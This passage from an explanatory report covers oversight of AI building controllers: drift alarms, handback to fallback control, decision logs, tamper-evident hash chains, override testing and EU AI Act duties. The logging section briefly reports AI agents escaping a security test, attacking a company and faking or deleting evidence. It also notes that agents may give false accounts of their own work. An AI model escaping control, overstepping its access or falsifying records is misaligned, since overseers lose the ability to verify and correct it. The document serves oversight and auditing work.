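| 5 | −16 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 128 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
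| 7 | 72 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 160 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 104 | 1.3 | 5.7 (alarm) |

No single day is more than two standard deviations above normal, so a simple alarm set at three would have stayed silent.

With these settings, the test takes 10.4 days on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, according to JMP, a maker of statistics software. A simple three-standard-deviation limit takes 44 days. The test takes 38 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, which in this building is about 4 per cent extra energy use, and 139 days to detect a shift of a quarter, or about 2 per cent.

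If nothing has changed, the two-sided test still gives a false alarm every 465 days on average. An owner with 100 buildings would receive about 78 a year. Testing five measurements in each building instead of one would raise that to about one a day, and staff who investigate that many false alarms will soon ignore alarms. A standard approximation suggests that raising $h$ from 5 to 6 would cut false alarms by almost two-thirds and delay detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about two days.

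The textbook figures assume that the residuals follow a normal distribution and that one day's residual doesn't depend on the previous day's. They also assume that the shift begins when $S$ is zero and then stays the same size. SigmaXL, another software maker, adds that the calculation treats the residuals' usual average and standard deviation as known, which is unlikely in practice.

Buildings often break the assumption about successive days, since a model that underestimates one humid day will probably underestimate the next. Ali and colleagues use a correlation of 0.70 between neighbouring days in their calculation. At that level, false alarms would come much more often than every 465 days. The operator can subtract 0.70 times yesterday's residual from today's, but this also hides much of a lasting shift. A shift of one standard deviation shrinks to

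$$\frac{1-0.7}{\sqrt{1-0.7^2}} \approx 0.42$$

standard deviations of the corrected residual. Judging by JMP's figures, the test would then take around 50 days to find it instead of 10. The operator should therefore replay the test on at least a year of the building's own records before choosing $h$, and count how many alarms it would have raised.

### From warning to handback

An alarm shows that the building no longer matches the prediction, but not why. New tenants or a broken sensor can trigger one even when the AI is working properly, so an alarm alone is not enough reason to take control away from it. The response should instead be proportionate to the size of the problem and the harm it could do. The table gives an example for an office.

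| Response | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | S above 5 for energy use | The AI continues, and someone checks the five causes within two working days |
| Narrower operating limits | S above 8, or alarms for both energy and room temperature | The AI may move a setpoint by 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C |
| Handback | S above 12 with no cause found, a room outside its comfort range for 30 minutes, or missing sensor data | The fallback takes control and the BMS notifies the operator |

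After a shift of one standard deviation, $S$ rises by about half a point a day. The operator would have about six days between the warning and the narrower limits, and another eight before the handback. A larger shift shortens these times. Comfort and missing data have fixed limits because people in a hot room should not have to wait for a statistical test.

The AI should have to do better to regain control than to keep it, or it may switch in and out repeatedly. The hotel system can put the AI in control after at least five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40 per cent, and it removes the AI when the measured rate reaches 60 per cent. In a simulation of one hotel unit, the comfort violation rate was already 57.4 per cent in the comparison case, so the upper limit is less loose than it looks. Another building would need limits based on its own record. An ordinary office would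 also need a period longer than five hours, which might cover only a mild morning.

After a repair, the operator can reset $S$ to zero. Changing the prediction itself needs more caution. New tenants are a good reason to change it, but an operator who adjusts it after every unexplained alarm will gradually come to treat poor performance as normal.

### Reporting that conditions are unfamiliar

Residuals reveal a problem only after the predictions have started to fail. Software can sometimes give an earlier warning by comparing current readings with the training data. If the AI was trained on days between 5 and 32 °C, a day at 38 °C is outside that range. Checking each variable separately can miss unusual combinations, though. The training data may include hot days and full buildings but no hot day with a full building, so the software should also measure how far the current combination is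 from the closest one in the training data.

In the Trane trials, several models each predicted the result of an action, and a wide spread among their predictions counted against it. Disagreement suggests that a prediction is unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because models trained on the same records can share the same mistake. The hotel system sends the previous forecast's error with each new forecast, which is a direct but slightly late indication of how far to trust the new one.

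Operators need to check confidence scores against results. About 76 per cent of forecasts made with 76 per cent confidence should turn out to be right. *IOGRUCloud* gives an example of a recommendation with that score, based on 23 similar growing cycles. If the score were simply the share of those cycles that went well, chance alone could easily move it by nine percentage points.

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework based on workshops with companies and public agencies, says that a model must give reliable uncertainty estimates or answer "I don't know" in unfamiliar conditions if safety depends on a person's judgement. In a building, that answer must also trigger an automatic action, because the operator may be asleep. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* points out that a controller cannot respond to uncertainty if the connection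 passes on only the forecast. The AI should therefore send the BMS a status value with each setpoint. A local program can then narrow the operating limits when the status is "uncertain" and start a handback when it is "outside training range".

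## What should be logged, and what can a log prove?

If the AI reports an "uncertain" status at 22:05, the BMS can respond at once. Someone who investigates the next morning can use that status only if the BMS also stored it, along with the readings behind it and the command that followed. *Before the Building Acts*, a trade essay, argues that the building industry mistakes monitoring for evidence. For example, an operator can see on a screen that a room is hot even though no system recorded how it got hot.

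### A record of one decision

Suppose a supervisory AI chooses the temperature setpoint for a hospital ward every five minutes. The ward was empty for cleaning during the day, with the setpoint at 17 °C, and patients moved back in at 22:00. The table shows a useful record of the AI's decision at 22:05. The figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision number | 48,213 |
| Time | 22:05:00 UTC, clock within 0.2 s of the reference |
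| Inputs and their quality | Ward at 17.1 °C, read 20 s ago, no fault flag; "occupied", from the bed-management system, 4 min old |
| Versions | Model 3.2, limits file 14 |
| Proposed action | Setpoint of 22.6 °C |
| Limits applied | Maximum 22.0 °C, so reduced to 22.0 °C |
| Command sent | 22.0 °C at priority level 10 |
| Reply from the BMS | Accepted |
| Setpoint in use, read back | 17.0 °C, from level 8 |
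| Physical result after 30 minutes | Ward at 17.0 °C, heating valve 10% open |
| Who | The AI's account; the level 8 value came from the login "day-engineer" |
| Reason for the override | Blank |

The BMS accepted the AI's command, but the ward stayed cold because an engineer's override outranked it. If the AI logged only the BMS's reply, it would record a success every five minutes all night. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on AI agents at an X-ray research centre in Illinois. It recommends logging every call an agent makes, with its inputs and the result returned, and never accepting the agent's own statement that it finished a task in place of that record.

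The log should include the AI's proposal as well as the command. If the model proposed 35 °C every night and the limit reduced it to 22 °C, a log of commands alone would look normal while the model was failing.

Different machines write these entries, so every entry must include the decision number. In an invented case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent emails documents out of a firm. For one email, the agent's log lacks the decision number and the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can establish whether a person had approved the email.

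### Why is the ward cold?

Correcting a fault can destroy the evidence of its cause. Suppose an engineer enters a setpoint of 17 °C for a hospital ward at BACnet priority level 8 and forgets to remove it. At 03:00 a nurse reports that the ward is cold, and a bedside thermometer reads 17 °C. The operator's first job is to warm the patients, but entering 22 °C at the same level overwrites the engineer's setpoint. It also erases the engineer's name, because BACnet keeps the source of only the last command at each level. Nobody can then tell why the ward was cold unless a log had already copied the old entry.

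Five different faults could produce the same cold ward.

| Fault | Wall sensor | AI's proposal | Reply | Setpoint in use | Valve command | Air leaving the heating coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | 22.4 °C | 22 °C | Accepted | 22 °C (level 10) | 0% | 16 °C |
| Poor AI decision | 17.0 °C | 17 °C | Accepted | 17 °C (level 10) | 10% | 18 °C |
| Rejected command | 17.0 °C | 22 °C | Error | 17 °C (level 10, old) | 10% | 18 °C |
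| Forgotten override | 17.0 °C | 22 °C | Accepted | 17 °C (level 8) | 10% | 18 °C |
| Failed valve | 17.0 °C | 22 °C | Accepted | 22 °C (level 10) | 100% | 16 °C |

If a sensor wrongly reads 22.4 °C, every command in the log can be right for a ward at that temperature. The investigator therefore needs a second source, such as the temperature of the air returning from the ward. A reading that doesn't change by even a tenth of a degree for hours is also suspicious.

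If the AI chose 17 °C, the occupancy entry shows where to look next. If the entry was "empty", the bed-management system or its connection supplied false information, and the model's choice was reasonable for that input. If it was "occupied", the model or its settings are at fault. In either case, the limits file should also be corrected, because it allowed 17 °C in a ward with patients.

The rejected command and the forgotten override produce the same temperatures and valve positions. Someone reading the log can tell them apart by the BMS's reply and the priority level that supplied the setpoint. ASHRAE (2024) quotes the BACnet rule that the Value_Source property must identify the source of the value in use. The property reads "None" if the setpoint has fallen back to its stored default. A missing reply needs different treatment from an error, because the BMS may have carried out the command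 and only the reply was lost. Reading the setpoint back shows whether the command was carried out.

If a log shows that a heating valve was commanded fully open but the air leaving the coil stayed cold, the valve may be stuck, but a failed boiler or pump would produce the same readings. A temperature sensor on the hot-water pipe can distinguish a stuck valve from the other two faults, because hot water still reaches a stuck valve.

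The table assumes one fault at a time, but a valve can also stick during a long override without anyone noticing, because it receives no command to open. After clearing the override, the operator should check that the air leaving the coil gets warmer.

### What BACnet logs leave out

Many building systems can already keep part of this record. ISO's edition of BACnet (ISO, 2022) includes two auditing features, the Audit Reporter and the Audit Log. The Audit Log combines the sender's and receiver's reports of a command into one timestamped record, according to Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is*.

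These features don't guarantee a useful log. ASHRAE's *135-2016bi Errata* (2020) lists the fields for the user, comments, priority and value written as optional, so a device could follow the standard and still omit who sent a command, why, and what it was. Chipkin's own BACnet software doesn't yet capture the actual audit records, though the company plans to add this. Before accepting a system, an owner should send a test command and read the record it leaves.

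BACnet also has trend logs, which store readings over time. Under the rules quoted in ASHRAE (2025), a trend log must record when a power failure interrupted it, when someone cleared it, and by how many seconds someone changed the clock. It can also record a failed attempt to read a sensor. These entries help an investigator tell a steady 17 °C from a gap in the data.

ASHRAE's *IC 135-2024-17* (2026) confirms that BACnet's standard export file leaves out records of clock changes and interruptions, and that a failed reading may appear only as missing data. The hospital should therefore keep the original log as well as the exported file.

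### Volume is the easy part

Logging 500 points every five minutes produces 144,000 records a day, or about 52.6 million a year. At 200 bytes each, a year's records take up about 10.5 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A fuller record of 5,000 bytes for each of the AI's decisions would add only about 0.5 GB.

A log becomes large if it stores everything the AI considered. Luo and colleagues' system for the Trane plants sampled 100,000 possible actions at each step, each with 12 values. At four bytes per value, storing them all would take about 500 GB a year. The software can instead save the chosen action, a few runners-up and the starting number for its random sampling. Engineers can recreate the rest by running the same model with that number and the same inputs.

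Small buffers in local controllers are a more common problem. A buffer with room for 1,000 readings of one point holds about three and a half days at five-minute intervals. If the ward is cold early on Saturday, the readings may be overwritten by Wednesday. A BACnet trend log can also stop recording when it is full, so it keeps the old readings and doesn't record the fault. A central server should therefore collect the records every day. The owner also has to decide how long to keep them, subject to any legal minimum.

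Missing context is harder to fix because nobody can add it later. If the bed-management system stores only each ward's current state, an investigator cannot find out what it sent at 22:05. Contractors may also have moved the "ward temperature" sensor into the corridor in spring without changing its name. The log should therefore include changes to equipment, sensor locations and point names.

Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the BMS clock runs seven minutes slow, the AI sends a command at 22:05, and the operator overrides it at 22:08. The BMS records the override at 22:01, so it appears to come before the command. Local time is also ambiguous when clocks go back in autumn, because an hour repeats and two different events can both carry the time 02:30. Every system should log in UTC and regularly check its clock against a common reference. *A Black Box for Agentic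 Processes* (Brömme, 2026) also recommends numbering events in sequence. This establishes their order within one log, while the shared decision number connects that log to the others.

Access rules must protect the log while still letting people use it. Anyone who can change a trend log's settings can clear it by setting its record count to zero, although the log must then record that this happened. The AI's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Brömme's proposal responds to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence of their actions. An AI that can only choose setpoints could not do this, but a more general software agent on the BMS server might.

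The records can also show when wards are empty and how individual staff work, so the hospital should restrict who may read them. It should still keep its own complete copy, because the supplier may be reluctant to provide one during a dispute.

### Linking records so that changes show

A hash function turns a record into a short number, and even a tiny change to the record produces a completely different number. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, uses this to link log entries:

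$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\; n,\; r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the content of entry $n$, $h_n$ is its hash, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous entry's hash, and $H$ is the standard hash function SHA-256. Suppose someone at the supplier changes a setpoint from 17.0 to 22.0 in entry 4,812. The entry no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate the hash, entry 4,813 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old one. Recalculating that hash breaks the next entry in turn, and so on to the end of the log.

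Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, or delete the last hundred entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), on a screening system for biological design, points out that a shortened chain still passes the check. The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the supplier's control. If the supplier sends both to the hospital's auditor at midnight, it cannot secretly change earlier entries. It could still change entries made since then, so sending the hash and count more often gives better protection.

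*Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a way to do this for smart devices. The method combines all the hashes from a period, such as an hour, into a tree with a single hash at the top, and publishes that top hash. Further data lets a checker narrow the time of an alteration down to less than a second. With SHA-256, publishing a hash every hour would take only about 280 kB a year.

An outside copy of the log matters most when people disagree about what happened. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in its cloud, lets users check whether the log has been altered, but they must trust Amazon as the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that users can't rely on this trust if the operator is a party to the dispute. They have the same problem with a supplier that keeps both the AI's log and the only program that can check it.

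The values 22 and 22.0 mean the same temperature but produce different hashes, so both parties need to agree on a fixed format in advance, or the check will report tampering where there was none. The hospital may also have to delete personal information, such as a patient's name in an override comment. *aiAuthZ* calculates the chain from hashes of the sensitive text, so operators can erase the text without breaking the chain.

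None of this shows that the original record was true. If the wall sensor read 22.4 °C in a ward that was at 17 °C, linked hashes preserve the false reading. Brömme claims only that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. Protection can also depend on when an attacker gets in. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach describe forward integrity, a guarantee that covers events from before someone took over the logging system. They also consider strong insider attacks and stress the importance of auditing the log.

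A chain also can't reveal an event that was never recorded. Zhao therefore treats completeness as a separate question and compares the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write. In the hospital, any AI command that appears in either the AI's log or the BMS's log should appear in both. This check would miss a command absent from both logs, although a heat meter or the ward's temperature might reveal its effects.

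### An explanation is another output

Suppose the record also contains the sentence "Setpoint lowered to save energy while the ward is empty." If a language model wrote it, the model may have had the same readings but no access to the calculation that chose 17 °C. The explanation may be correct, but it is a separate output and needs checking just as the setpoint does. *Before the Building Acts* warns that a polished explanation can make weak evidence look strong.

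Engineers can test the explanation by replaying the decision. They load the same model with the same readings and random starting number, and confirm that it chooses 17 °C again. Then they change "empty" to "occupied" and rerun it. If the setpoint rises to 22 °C, occupancy affected the choice. If it stays at 17 °C, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

Even a successful replay has limits. Changing only the occupancy entry can create a combination of inputs that was not in the model's training data, because a full ward usually has more carbon dioxide in the air than an empty one. The test also shows only how the output responds, not why the model learned to respond that way.

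Replaying a decision requires the exact model that made it. The networks in the Trane trials were retrained every day, so replaying a year of decisions would require 365 saved versions. The system also sometimes chose an action to learn from the result. Its log should mark these experiments, because it would be false to explain them as attempts to save energy.

People's explanations need the same caution. If an engineer types "sensor fault", the log shows the reason they gave, which may be wrong. Zhao notes that a confirmation logged under a person's account doesn't show what that person understood or intended. If several people share a login such as "day-engineer", the log may not even show who gave the confirmation.

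### Does the override work?

If a supplier tells the hospital that "operators can always override the AI", nobody can check the claim as worded. Zhao says a checkable claim must name the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how to decide the result. The hospital could instead ask whether, according to the BMS's log, every level 8 command on a ward setpoint in January changed the setpoint in use within one minute. One verified failure is enough to answer no, but answering yes requires evidence that the log contains every such command. If neither is available, nobody can tell whether every command worked.

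The hospital needs to know whether the override exists, whether it worked in a test, and whether it worked when someone needed it. The table suggests who needs each kind of evidence and when to renew it.

| Evidence | Example | Who needs it | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The override exists | The BMS gives operators level 8 and the AI level 10 | The owner and the integrator, when they accept the system | After any change to BMS settings or accounts, with an automatic daily comparison |
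| It worked in a test | An operator typed 22 °C, the valve opened and the air warmed | Operators, inspectors, and the owner before giving the AI more freedom | After updates to the BMS, the AI's connection or its limits, and before each heating season |
| It worked in a real event | An operator overrode the AI at 03:05 and the ward warmed up | The owner deciding whether to keep the AI, and other hospitals thinking of buying it | Nobody can schedule this; after an update, review whether past events still apply |

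Settings show only what could happen. For example, an operator may have permission to write at level 8, while a broken network card prevents the command from arriving. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) therefore wants tests that present the system with a risky change and check whether the monitor catches it. A takeover drill also tests whether the staff can use the controls.

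Tests leave out much of what happens in a real event. Qin and colleagues report that their safety layer recovered successfully in 90.7 per cent of cases, but the faults were simulated. In a real fault at 03:00, the operator may be busy elsewhere, and a valve may not have moved for months.

Real events are also too few to establish reliability on their own. After three overrides without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty successful tests lower that limit to about 10 per cent, but only for conditions like those in the tests.

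A full test after every update is impractical if the model retrains each night. If the override works entirely inside the building management system (BMS), a new model cannot affect it, so the old test remains valid. Tests of the model's own behaviour need repeating, but the supplier can run them automatically on recorded readings before the new version takes control. A change to the BMS program or the AI's access rights requires a new test on the real equipment. Evidence from a real event should include the version numbers in use at the time, so that people can later see how much of the system has changed.

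## What do laws and official guidance require?

In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will require work such as keeping good logs and testing overrides from December 2027, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. This classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, so the same algorithm can be high-risk in a heating plant but not in an office.

### Is building AI low-risk?

A system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The most relevant Annex III entry, which Springlex reproduces, covers AI "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

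An AI that chooses the supply-air temperature in an office is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, they exclude most smart-home appliances meant for comfort or efficiency, if a failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The same reasoning should apply to an office.

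A district-heating network is different because many buildings depend on it. Even there, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions an AI must meet. It must be a safety component, it must be used in running one of the listed services, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, so an AI that only improves efficiency or cost does not qualify.

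A heating company might use one AI to save fuel by lowering the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and another to detect dangerous pressure and close a valve before a pipe bursts. The fuel-saving AI is probably not high-risk, provided that separate controls keep the network safe. The pressure AI probably is high-risk if the company is a critical entity. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's page of official examples, has no example of an AI controlling a heating network. Its only heating example, a patrol robot that can detect trouble in a plant but can't act on it, is not high-risk. The closest comparison is an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, which is high-risk.

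| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an office's supply-air temperature | No | Its purpose is comfort and efficiency |
| Chooses a heating network's water temperature to save fuel | Probably not | Separate controls protect the network |
| Closes a valve when a heating network's pressure is dangerous | Probably, at a critical entity | It prevents physical damage |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes, at a critical entity | It protects the building and people |
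| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes, at a critical entity | It directly affects road safety |
| Tunes the burner in a household gas appliance | Yes, as part of a product | A failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion |

The comparison with the gas burner makes the answer for the fuel-saving AI less certain. The burner's AI is also meant to improve efficiency, but the Act's definition of a safety component includes any AI whose failure would endanger people or property. A heating network's AI could also endanger people if it failed and sent lukewarm water to thousands of flats on a −15 °C night. For infrastructure, however, the draft guidelines and *Recital 55*, an introductory passage that helps people interpret the Act, focus on whether the AI provides direct protection.

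A heating company should therefore ask what would happen if the AI sent the worst command it could, rather than rely on the word "optimisation". The company has a good case that the AI is not a safety component if conventional limits would keep the flats warm, but a weak one if nothing else would prevent the harm.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, another summary of the drafts, having a person approve an AI's actions does not change its risk class. Some of the Commission's examples fit badly with this. An AI that detects unusual data in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if an operator checks the anomalies to inform a decision. A grid company could describe much the same software either way. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and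 only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

The condition about critical entities also means that the same pressure AI is high-risk at a designated company but not at an undesignated one next door, although a burst pipe would do equal harm. A designated company need not tell its supplier about its status. It can just ask for a system that meets the high-risk rules, so the supplier may learn from a tender which rules apply to its product.

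A hospital could be a critical entity too, since Sharma and Pursiainen list health among the directive's 11 sectors. But a hospital heating its own wards does not clearly count as "the supply of heating", and none of the Commission's examples covers it. An AI that controls a hospital's heating can therefore fall outside the high-risk class, even if it can leave patients in wards at 17 °C.

### Who has to do what

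The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", which in a building is usually the owner. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises the supplier's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the legal text of the owner's duties. The table covers only high-risk systems.

| Duty | Supplier | Owner |
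|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, write technical documentation, declare that the system conforms, register it | Prepare to follow the supplier's instructions; as an employer, inform affected workers and their representatives |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can override and stop it | Assign competent people with enough authority and support |
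| Monitoring | Monitor the system after sale | Watch it in use and suspend it if it may present a risk |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, investigate and correct | Inform the supplier immediately, then the authorities |

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The owner must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and the copy of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets the same minimum for the supplier. Each is responsible only for the logs it controls, so if the supplier hosts the only log, the owner is not required to keep one.

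Six months is a short time to keep heating logs, because a log from January could be deleted by August, before anyone can compare it with one from the next winter. Both articles also require a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which for heating arguably means more than a year.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, remain aware that people tend to rely on that output too much, and stop the system "in a safe state". For a heating network in a frost, the safe state has to be the tested fallback, because turning everything off would be unsafe.

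Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not ban full automation. It requires the supplier to design for human oversight, where relevant with built-in limits that the AI cannot override. The owner must then find people with the competence, training and authority to exercise that oversight. A night operator who must wake a manager for permission before pressing the stop button probably lacks that authority.

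Owners who control the data going into the AI must also make sure that data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, a duty they could easily overlook. A heating company would have trouble showing that its data met this standard if its contractors had moved an outdoor sensor next to a warm exhaust.

An owner who has reason to believe that the AI may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must tell the supplier and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system. In practice, an owner needs a working fallback to obey this law, because the AI on a heating network can't be suspended in January unless another controller can run the network.

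An owner also takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A heating company should expect these duties if its engineers extend the fuel-saving AI to control pressure. An employer should expect them too if it builds an AI agent to judge staff performance from an office's occupancy data, even though the comfort controller that collected the data was not high-risk.

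### Reporting a serious incident

Suppose the pressure AI wrongly closes a main valve on a January night, and 3,000 homes lose their heating for 30 hours. The Act requires a report only if this is a "serious incident". The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

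The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the supplier to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI caused it or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier or, where applicable, the owner becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days if someone has died and two days if infrastructure has been irreversibly disrupted. Since the heating came back after 30 hours, the supplier could argue that the disruption was reversible and that the two-day limit does not apply. If a resident was taken to hospital with hypothermia, the 15-day limit would still apply. The first report may be incomplete.

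The owner must tell the supplier immediately. If it can't reach the supplier, perhaps because the company has closed, the reporting rules apply to the owner instead.

After reporting, the supplier must investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the AI in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This addresses part of the problem in the cold ward, where the first repair erased the evidence. An AI that retrains every night could erase the evidence on its own, so the supplier should save the current version and stop the retraining at once. The rule does not prevent the operator from switching to the fallback to warm the homes.

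Many infrastructure incidents may never be reported to the AI authorities, because the AI Act requires a supplier with equivalent reporting duties under another EU law to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives critical infrastructure under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as an example. But the exception depends on the supplier's own duties. If a heating company has duties under NIS 2 and its software supplier does not, the text of the Act seems to leave the supplier with the full duty to report. The two companies should settle this before an incident, because the two-day deadline leaves too little time to do so afterwards.

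### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the pressure AI, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, such as the gas appliance. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still gave 2 December 2027 for a duty on certain users of Annex III systems.

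Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. Suppliers still lack standards for most of what they have to build.

Many existing systems will stay exempt for longer. McCann FitzGerald says that Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use them must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether years of nightly retraining count as a significant change, though replacing one kind of controller with another probably does. The exemption also gives owners a reason not to add a better override, because the redesign could bring an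 old system under the full rules.

### What nine security agencies advise

Operators of an office AI outside the high-risk class can still follow the voluntary guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies. They wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology (OT) explicitly includes building management, fire control and physical access systems.

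CISA and its partners tell owners to inventory their AI components and log each one's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in those logs, distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts.

Under the guidance, owners should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. They should add AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing emergency procedures. The guidance doesn't include figures for any of this, such as how far performance may fall before the plant switches back or how long to keep a log. An owner could therefore technically follow it with a threshold so loose that it never triggers the switch.

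The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They want training that maintains those skills and teaches staff to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. An operator who suspects a false reading could put a hand near the air vent or use a separate thermometer. The contract terms that let operators disable AI features should also state when they may do so.

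The agencies give unusually firm advice on language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Under this advice, the AI agents that suppliers now sell to building owners could sort alarms for a person but should not decide whether to ignore a smoke alarm.

Some of the advice is hard to follow when a supervisory AI runs in the cloud. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. This suits an AI that only predicts when a pump will fail, but a supervisory AI also has to send setpoints back. One solution is for a local program to fetch the setpoint from the cloud every five minutes and check it against the operating limits. The supplier then needs no open connection into the building, though a bad setpoint can still arrive.

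CISA and its partners admit that current AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than physical plants. Sharma and Pursiainen point to two international documents that fit physical plants better. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions, including the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system, take control of it in time and verify that they can do so.

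### Inspecting building AI like a fire system

An owner's claim to follow voluntary guidance does not require an inspector to visit the building. In the opinion piece *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems the Same*, Michaels proposes that New York City inspect AI in private buildings much as it inspects fire systems. She is a master's student in global security who has worked in construction management.

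Under her proposal, AI that controls access, safety or core building functions would need a permit and a plan review from the Department of Buildings. Before people moved in, independent reviewers would test what happens when the cloud connection fails or a sensor gives false readings. They would return every year, or at least every two years, to check that the system still matches its documented purpose. They would also review software versions and suppliers' access, and check a sample of the decision logs for drift.

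Her main reason is that inspectors developed their methods for steel, pipes and wiring, which stay as they are. But a supplier can change a fan's speed or an alarm threshold remotely, months after the last inspection. She also describes AI systems that control when smoke fans speed up and which doors unlock in an emergency.

Michaels cites the ransomware attack that disrupted the operations and customer-facing systems of Johnson Controls, a building-controls company, in September 2023. The case shows that an attack on a supplier can harm the buildings it serves. It is weak evidence for inspecting AI, because a criminal attack on a company's computers differs from a bad decision by a controller, and an inspector in New York could not have prevented the attack.

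She writes that the city has no requirement to inspect AI control software in private buildings, and that neither the buildings department nor the fire department audits AI decisions after people move in. An owner should confirm this with both departments before relying on it, because it comes from an opinion piece rather than the city's codes.

An annual visit is also a weak check on a system that retrains every night, because the inspector sees only one of 365 versions. The inspection would work better on the parts that should not change. The inspector could disconnect the AI and time the handback, try to send a setpoint outside the operating limits, and check that an operator's override reaches the equipment. These tests resemble a fire inspection, in which someone triggers the alarm and checks whether the fans start.

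Michaels gives no costs. As a rough estimate, if each annual retest takes three engineer-days at Mulayim and colleagues' figure of $1,000 or more a day, it would cost at least $3,000. If an AI cuts a large office's $200,000 heating and cooling bill by 10 per cent, the owner keeps up to $17,000 of the $20,000 saving. In a smaller building with a $25,000 bill, the same percentage cut would save $2,500, which is less than the cost of the retest. The city would also have to train inspectors, and the building's staff would have to attend the tests.

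A narrower rule would keep most of the safety benefit. The city could require regular tests where AI can affect smoke control, door release or backup power, and let owners of ordinary comfort controllers file their own test records. Owners could then avoid most of the expense by keeping AI away from the safety systems, which is also safer.

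## Can people take over in time, and how is takeover rehearsed?

An inspector who disconnects an AI and times the handback needs to know how long the building can wait. For temperature, a rough answer is

$$t = \frac{C\,\Delta T}{Q}$$

Here $C$ is the heat needed to warm the building and its contents by one degree, $\Delta T$ is the temperature change that people or equipment can tolerate, and $Q$ is the difference between the heat flow in and the heat flow out.

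### Eight minutes or five and a half hours

| | Data hall without cooling | Office without heating |
|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity, $C$ | 50 MJ/K | 2,000 MJ/K |
| Tolerable change, $\Delta T$ | 10 K | 2 K |
| Net heat flow, $Q$ | 1 MW | 200 kW |
| Time available, $t$ | 500 seconds (about 8 minutes) | 20,000 seconds (about 5.6 hours) |

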